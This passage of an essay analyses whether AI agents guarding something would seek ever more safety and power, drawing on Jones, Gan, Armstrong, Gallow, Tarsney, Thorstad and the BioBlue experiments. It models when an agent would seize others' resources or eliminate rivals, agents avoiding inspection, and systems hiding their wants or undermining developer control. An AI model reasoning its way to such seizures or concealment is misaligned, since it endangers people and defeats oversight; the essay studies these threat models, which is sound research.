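In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, Hall's co-author on health spending, applies similar reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

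For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk was worthwhile even when he gave no weight to future generations. According to the newspaper DT Next, his simulations averaged 8%, a figure he called "stunning".

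His estimates vary a lot with the assumptions, and Klement reports some of the alternatives in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*. If the assumed risk is halved, optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. If spending can reduce the risk by only 20% instead of by half, the figure is 5.9%, and if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren, it rises to 29.5%. Stanford GSB (2026) notes in an article about his work that nobody can give an exact figure without knowing how large the risk is, how soon it might arrive and how effective the spending would be.

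The best amount to spend on reducing a risk depends on how much the spending reduces it, as well as on the value of avoiding it. Suppose removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, and every $10,000 spent per person halves the risk. By the same reasoning as for the dikes, the best amount to spend is about $28,000 per person, which leaves a risk of about 0.14%. If each halving cost $100,000 per person instead, the first dollar would bring only 69 cents of benefit, so it would be best to spend nothing.

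In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds a model of an AI company around this uncertainty about effectiveness. The company divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research, and each fixed addition to its safety knowledge halves the hazard. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan considers a rule that caps the monthly hazard at about 1% and delays development by at most a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can satisfy both limits. At a somewhat higher productivity, doing safety research first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. At the productivity the scenario assumes, the smallest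 loss to customers under a policy of this kind is 4.1%.

Jones and Gan each study a danger that lasts for years or decades, and neither assumes that anyone cares about an endless future. The sums Jones estimates are large because the lives already at stake have a high value.

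## Can the demand for more safety ever stop?

The hardest agent to satisfy is one like Soares's broom, which has spare resources and nothing else to do with them.

Suppose such an agent has to keep a statue intact for 1,000 years. The hazard is 1% a year without protection, and each unit of protection divides it by ten. With no protection, the statue has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting. One unit raises that to 37%, two to 90%, three to 99% and four to 99.9%. From then on, each unit removes nine tenths of the remaining risk, so the tenth unit adds only about nine in a billion to the chance of lasting.

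These returns diminish very steeply, but the agent still has no reason to stop, because the next unit brings some gain and would bring none if used otherwise. Diminishing returns therefore limit the agent's total gain without limiting how many units it will use.

This would change if each unit used up even a tiny share of the value of success. If that share were a millionth, the agent would stop after seven units. If it were a million times smaller, the agent would stop after 13. The agent would use many more units if they gave weaker protection. For example, if the hazard were 1% a year divided by the number of units, the agent would stop at about 3,200 units with the larger share and 3.2 million with the smaller one.

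The agent might also hold most of its resources in reserve to meet threats that nobody foresaw. It would still want the reserve to grow, even though leaving it unspent would look like restraint.

### Goals with a threshold

A designer could ask the agent to make the statue at least 99% safe, instead of as safe as possible. An agent that accepts any plan above some standard is a *satisficer*, while a *maximiser* always chooses the best plan available. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote about backup copies with Sandberg, explained in *Agents that don't become maximisers* why a threshold may not restrain an agent.

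In his model, a satisficer's score is 1 if the expected value of its plan reaches a threshold c, and 0 otherwise. For the statue, the expected value is the probability of survival, and c is 0.99. One night guard might make the statue 99.2% safe, while filling the galaxy with fortifications might make it 99.9999999% safe. Both plans score 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The plan a maximiser would choose meets the threshold if any plan does, so a satisficer can act like a maximiser, or rewrite itself into one, without breaking its rule.

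Whether the agent stops at the night guard depends on how it chooses between acceptable plans. If it picks the one that uses the fewest resources, it will hire the guard and leave the galaxy alone. But saving resources is then a second goal, and without it the threshold wouldn't restrain the agent.

The threshold also has to apply to the probability of success. Suppose the goal is instead to have at least 99 of 100 statues standing in 1,000 years, and the agent scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its expected score is then the probability that at least 99 survive, which it can always try to raise a little further, as the broom does. When a commenter suggested that satisficers should work this way, Armstrong answered that this is ordinary maximising with a different score.

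A goal of 99% safety must also specify a period. If it means 99% for each year, the statue has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. If it means 99% for the next century, and the agent reassesses this every year, a constant hazard of about 0.01% a year is enough. The agent could then keep the same defences forever, and the statue would have a half-life of about 6,900 years. If it means 99% over all time, the cumulative hazard must stay below about 0.01, so the agent has to keep lowering the risk forever. A hazard floor would make that impossible, so every plan would score 0 in Armstrong's model and the agent would have no reason to protect the statue.

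Armstrong also considered an agent that must keep its expected value within a range, which is meant to rule out extreme plans. For the statue, the range might be 99% to 99.9%, so too much safety would count as failure. A commenter asked what would stop such an agent from hugely increasing its intelligence and resources just to have a 99.999% chance of staying in the range instead of a 99.9% chance.

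Armstrong replied that nothing would prevent this or require it. If the target is an expected value between 0.8 and 1, a plan with a 90% chance of complete success meets it. The agent might worry that its sensors or calculations are slightly wrong, but that only lowers the 90% to, say, 89%, which is still in the range. Unlike the broom, an agent with such a target can therefore tolerate its own doubts, provided it leaves some margin.

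But Armstrong conceded that the range was no real improvement on the threshold, because the agent could still follow an extreme plan if it deliberately made the plan less effective. For example, it could fortify the galaxy and then smash the statue with 0.5% probability, which would bring the statue's chance of survival to about 99.5%.

The agent would also have a reason to avoid some information. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to keep its belief in some claim between 0.4 and 0.6, and whose best move is therefore not to watch a video that would show whether the claim is true. A guard with a target range might likewise choose not to inspect the statue.

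Such an agent can make choices that don't fit any consistent ranking. In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent wants an expected value between 4 and 6. It has three options, worth 0, 5 and 10, and one will be removed at random before it chooses. Always taking the better remaining option gives an average of 8.3, which is too high. The agent can get an average of 5 by choosing 5 over 0, 10 over 5, and 0 over 10. This shows that an agent able to rewrite itself need not become a maximiser, but Armstrong thought the design was very unstable and would usually turn into something else.

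### Defences that add danger

Protection can be dangerous in itself. A museum that hires more guards also hands out more keys, and each new guard has a small chance of starting a fire or robbing the place. Suppose each unit of security stock s adds b to the yearly hazard, while the danger from outside falls exponentially. The total hazard is

H(s) = a × e^(−ks) + b × s

where a is the hazard without protection and k measures how effective each unit is. A little more protection lowers the outside danger at a rate of ak × e^(−ks) per unit and adds danger at a rate of b. The two are equal at

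s* = (1/k) × ln(ak/b)

Beyond s*, more protection makes the object less safe. If b is larger than ak, even the first bit of protection adds more risk than it removes, so the best stock is zero.

In the table, the hazard is 1% a year without protection. Each unit of protection divides the outside danger by ten but adds a danger of one in a million a year.

| Units of protection | Yearly danger from outside | Yearly danger from the defences | Total yearly hazard |
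|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | none | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 4.4 (the best stock) | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 229,000 | 1 in 208,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 167,000 | 1 in 166,000 |
| 20 | effectively zero | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

At the stock of defences that minimises total danger, the defences themselves cause about nine tenths of the danger that remains. An agent facing these numbers would stop adding defences at that point, even if it had unlimited idle resources and wanted only safety.

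The agent would still have a reason to look for safer defences. If each unit added a tenth as much danger, the best number of units would rise by only one, and the total hazard would fall to about 1 in 1.7 million. The agent would stop for good only if it could find no safer kind of protection. As long as b, the danger each unit adds, can't reach zero, the defences themselves will keep the total hazard above zero.

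Defences can also add danger by provoking others. Neighbours who see an agent building walls may suspect it of preparing an attack and may arm themselves. The philosopher Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. Nobody has measured this effect for a powerful AI, and it may not grow in proportion to s. The formula therefore shows that a stopping point can exist, but not where it would be.

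Fear of provoking others restrains an agent only while they can hurt it. Suppose an agent protecting an object lives peacefully among rivals, and the object has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destroyed each year. Getting rid of the rivals would cut that risk to one in a million, but the attempt has a 10% chance of failing and destroying the object. An agent that maximizes the expected number of years the object survives would attack, because that raises the average from 10,000 years to 900,000. An agent whose task ends in 50 years would keep the peace, because it then has a 99.5% chance of success, compared with at most 90% if it attacks.

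### Risks too small to measure

At some point, an agent may be unable to tell a yearly risk of 10^−12 from one of 10^−15, and experience won't settle the matter. If an object faces a constant hazard, its surviving n years is strong evidence only against yearly hazards above about 3/n, since a higher hazard would have left it less than a 5% chance of lasting that long. To show that the hazard is below 10^−12, the agent would have to watch the object for about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe. It could instead watch a trillion similar objects for three years, but it would probably miss dangers that strike them all at once or haven't appeared yet.

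The agent therefore has to rely on calculation, and may leave something out. Suppose it calculates a hazard of 10^−12 a year but sees a one in a million chance that it has overlooked a danger of 1 in 10,000 a year. That possibility adds 10^−10 to its estimate, a hundred times more than all the dangers it knows about. Cutting the known dangers from 10^−12 to 10^−15 would lower the overall estimate by only about 1%.

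This changes what the agent spends its resources on, but the agent doesn't stop seeking more safety. It would put any idle resources into research on dangers it might have missed, or into general precautions, such as distant copies, that help against many dangers at once.

Uncertainty about an action's side effects doesn't stop the demand for more safety either. Suppose a new wall would cut a known risk by 10^−13 a year, and its side effects are as likely to help as to harm, by similar amounts. The side effects cancel out on average, so the agent still builds the wall. It would leave things alone only if it expected the side effects to be harmful on balance. That expectation is often reasonable for a system that already works well, since most untested changes to a reliable machine make it worse. The agent might then conclude that doing nothing is safest, at least until it learns more.

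An agent might also stop because of how it stores numbers. The standard 64-bit format for decimals can't distinguish 1 − 10^−17 from 1, so a program that stored its chance of success this way would calculate no benefit from removing the last 10^−17 of risk. But this limit would be an accident of programming, and storing the chance of failure instead would remove it.

### An agent with many wants

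Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one insatiable want is enough to make an AI want more resources when those resources would otherwise sit idle. Once its other wants are fully met, the AI will put everything left over toward the insatiable one, however weak it is.

But other people own and use most of the resources in the world and would resist losing them, so taking those resources would be risky. Suppose the agent's satisfied wants are worth 1 in total, and taking over would add ε by serving its insatiable want. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and if it fails, the agent loses everything. It is worth making only if q × (1 + ε) is greater than 1, or

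q > 1/(1 + ε)

If ε is 1, the agent needs better than even odds. If ε is 0.001, it needs a chance of success above 99.9%.

A weak want therefore can't justify a risky seizure, but it could justify one that is almost certain to work. A far more capable AI might have that near-certainty, but some concern for the people it would harm could still restrain it. If it counts that harm as a loss of m, success is worth 1 + ε − m. When m is at least ε, even certain success wouldn't justify the seizure.

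Greater capability makes failure less likely, but it doesn't reduce m. Gallow makes a similar point about costs in general. Some people told him that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence very little. He replied that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim already assumes something about what the superintelligence desires.

The size of ε depends on in what sense the want is insatiable. For the broom, which is already 99.9% sure of success, ε is only about 0.001. For a year-counting agent, a lower hazard can multiply the expected number of years a thousandfold, so ε may be enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is therefore much stronger for an AI that always wants more of something than for one that only wants to be surer of what it has.

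Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that writers on AI risk often treat agents as having only one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He thinks the first claim does little to support the third.

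Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have some goals their designers didn't intend. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment (a very small m), or want something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm (a very large ε).

He doubts that training will produce such extreme goals, partly because language models understand morality fairly well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But this is weak evidence about what a model would do over a long task, because GPT-4o was answering a direct question about an obviously monstrous plan, and models can understand a goal and still stop following it.

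One proposal in 2026 was for developers to give AI systems some of what they want. Many unintended wants, such as a wish for high scores from whoever grades the system's work, might take little to satisfy. Developers would first find out what the system wanted, then give it nearly all of that on every task unless they caught the system undermining their control. They could add a small bonus to encourage good work. A system with only such wants would have little reason to rebel unless its chance of success was about as high as its confidence that the developers would keep the deal.

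The proposal's author doesn't expect it to work for an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. Even with weaker systems, it could backfire if only some of the wants were easy to satisfy. If a system mostly wanted high scores but also had a slight desire for long-term power, satisfying the first want would leave the desire for power to guide its behavior. The system might also work less hard, refuse to reveal its wants or distrust the developers' promises. When the author asked Claude Opus 4.6 what it wanted, it generally denied having such preferences, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity.

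Repeated risk adds a further difficulty because nobody can guarantee a system high scores forever, even if a high score on today's task is easy to provide. This would not matter to a system that cared only about each task as it came, but one that wanted high scores to continue indefinitely would be a guarding agent, protecting the arrangement that provides them.

### Does almost every goal favour power?

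The argument from repeated risk applies only to an AI that has something to protect, and not every AI does. It would apply much more widely if nearly any goal gave an agent reasons to survive and gather resources.

Gallow tested this idea by imagining a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, then asking which choices it would probably make. In a one-off decision between two acts, it is equally likely to choose either, because for every set of desires that favours gathering resources, an equally likely set favours leaving them alone.

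He did find three tendencies. An agent with several options is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In many cases, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. It also tends to prefer choices that lead to further choices. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others, and it knows what they all are. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is only a one in ten chance that it likes today's best, so it will usually wait.

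A preference for further choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. The agent has only one plan in which it takes the safe option immediately, but many in which it plays at least one round. An agent with random desires is therefore much more likely to pull the trigger, other things being equal. Gallow also sees no general reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance, and he notes that an agent that makes itself smarter may not know what it will then choose to do.

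In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea. He also assumes an agent with random final goals that maximises expected value, and treats power roughly as the ability to bring about a range of outcomes. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often doesn't predict what an agent will do, because its options can't always be ranked by power. For example, if one option gives an agent control over the land and another gives it control over the sea, nobody can say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants to do.

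The ranking becomes clearer as power approaches its limit, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about its favourite. Tarsney therefore thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This matters for the argument from repeated risk, because defending something against every threat would take about that much power. But he assumes that the agent cares only about the final outcome, so an agent that objected to the means of getting there would need separate treatment.

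Tarsney also points out that Gallow and Thorstad mostly show that the claim that AI will seek power lacks support, and don't offer a general argument that it won't. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) examines several attempts to prove the claim. In one, from 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares model an agent that can move resources between regions of the universe and cares about what happens in some of them. The agent strips the resources from any region it doesn't care about whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere. If it cares about a region by at most some amount c, it still strips that region when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

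This resembles the comparison between ε and m. An agent leaves people alone if it cares about them more than about what it could do with their resources. Thorstad objects that the theorem gives no reason to think c will be small, since designers would presumably want to make it large. He adds that designers could limit how much the agent values any goal, make the agent averse to risk, or have it ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic. These measures would help only if designers could reliably build them in, which the theorem doesn't address either.

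These disputes matter less for an AI that already has something to guard, because its goal isn't random and losing the object would usually defeat that goal. Gallow's results leave open how much such an agent would do to protect the object, and they give little reason to expect agents without that goal to behave the same way.

### Experiments with bounded goals

A few experiments have given AI systems goals for which more is not always better. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks modelled on biology and economics. Each model did ten 100-step runs of each task. At every step, it received the full history, including its rewards, and replied with one or two numbers.

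In the simplest test of a bounded goal, each model had to keep a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model earned a point for each unit it added but received a heavy penalty if the quantity strayed more than ten units from the target. Both models mostly succeeded, and would do nothing when the quantity was high enough.

The models did much worse with two independent quantities. In one run, GPT-4o mini balanced both for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it finished 227 units above its target. In another run, it added increasingly large amounts at nearly every step. By step 99, the second quantity was almost 11,000 units above the target, and adding 325 more gained 325 points but incurred a penalty of nearly 110,000.

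In another task, two totals could grow without limit, but each added unit earned less than the last. The model could add ten units a step and did best if it kept the totals even. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten into the first total from step 11 onward, finishing with 1,076 and 154. An even split would have earned about a third more from growth alone. In the last step, the model earned about one point for growth and lost 460 for the imbalance. An explicit reminder to balance the totals improved performance but didn't prevent every failure.

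Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures look like runaway maximising rather than confusion, because the models often behaved sensibly at first and then went wrong in systematic ways. They suggest that a model may copy its own recent actions, fall back on a habit of maximising, or have learned in training to add separate rewards together. Copying could explain a good deal. In the run that reached 11,000, for example, the model mostly added five more units than it had the time before, as if it were continuing a number pattern.

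The evidence has other limits. Both models date from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the patterns by reading through the runs. They report selected examples without overall failure rates, and some runs went well throughout. The results show that a model can lose track of a bounded goal over a long task, but not how often this happens or whether newer models do the same.

Thorstad describes an older experiment with a much simpler system, which its designers trained to open chests with keys. The system learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A guarding agent could similarly keep stockpiling defences after they stopped making anything safer. Thorstad doubts that a system with a broad understanding of the world would make this mistake.

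None of these experiments measures whether an AI keeps spending on ever smaller risks. In *BioBlue*, the models aimed for a level they could see rather than a probability of survival, and overshooting it was simply a mistake. A direct test would give a system a budget that it can spend only on reducing a danger, purchase by purchase, and record when it stops.
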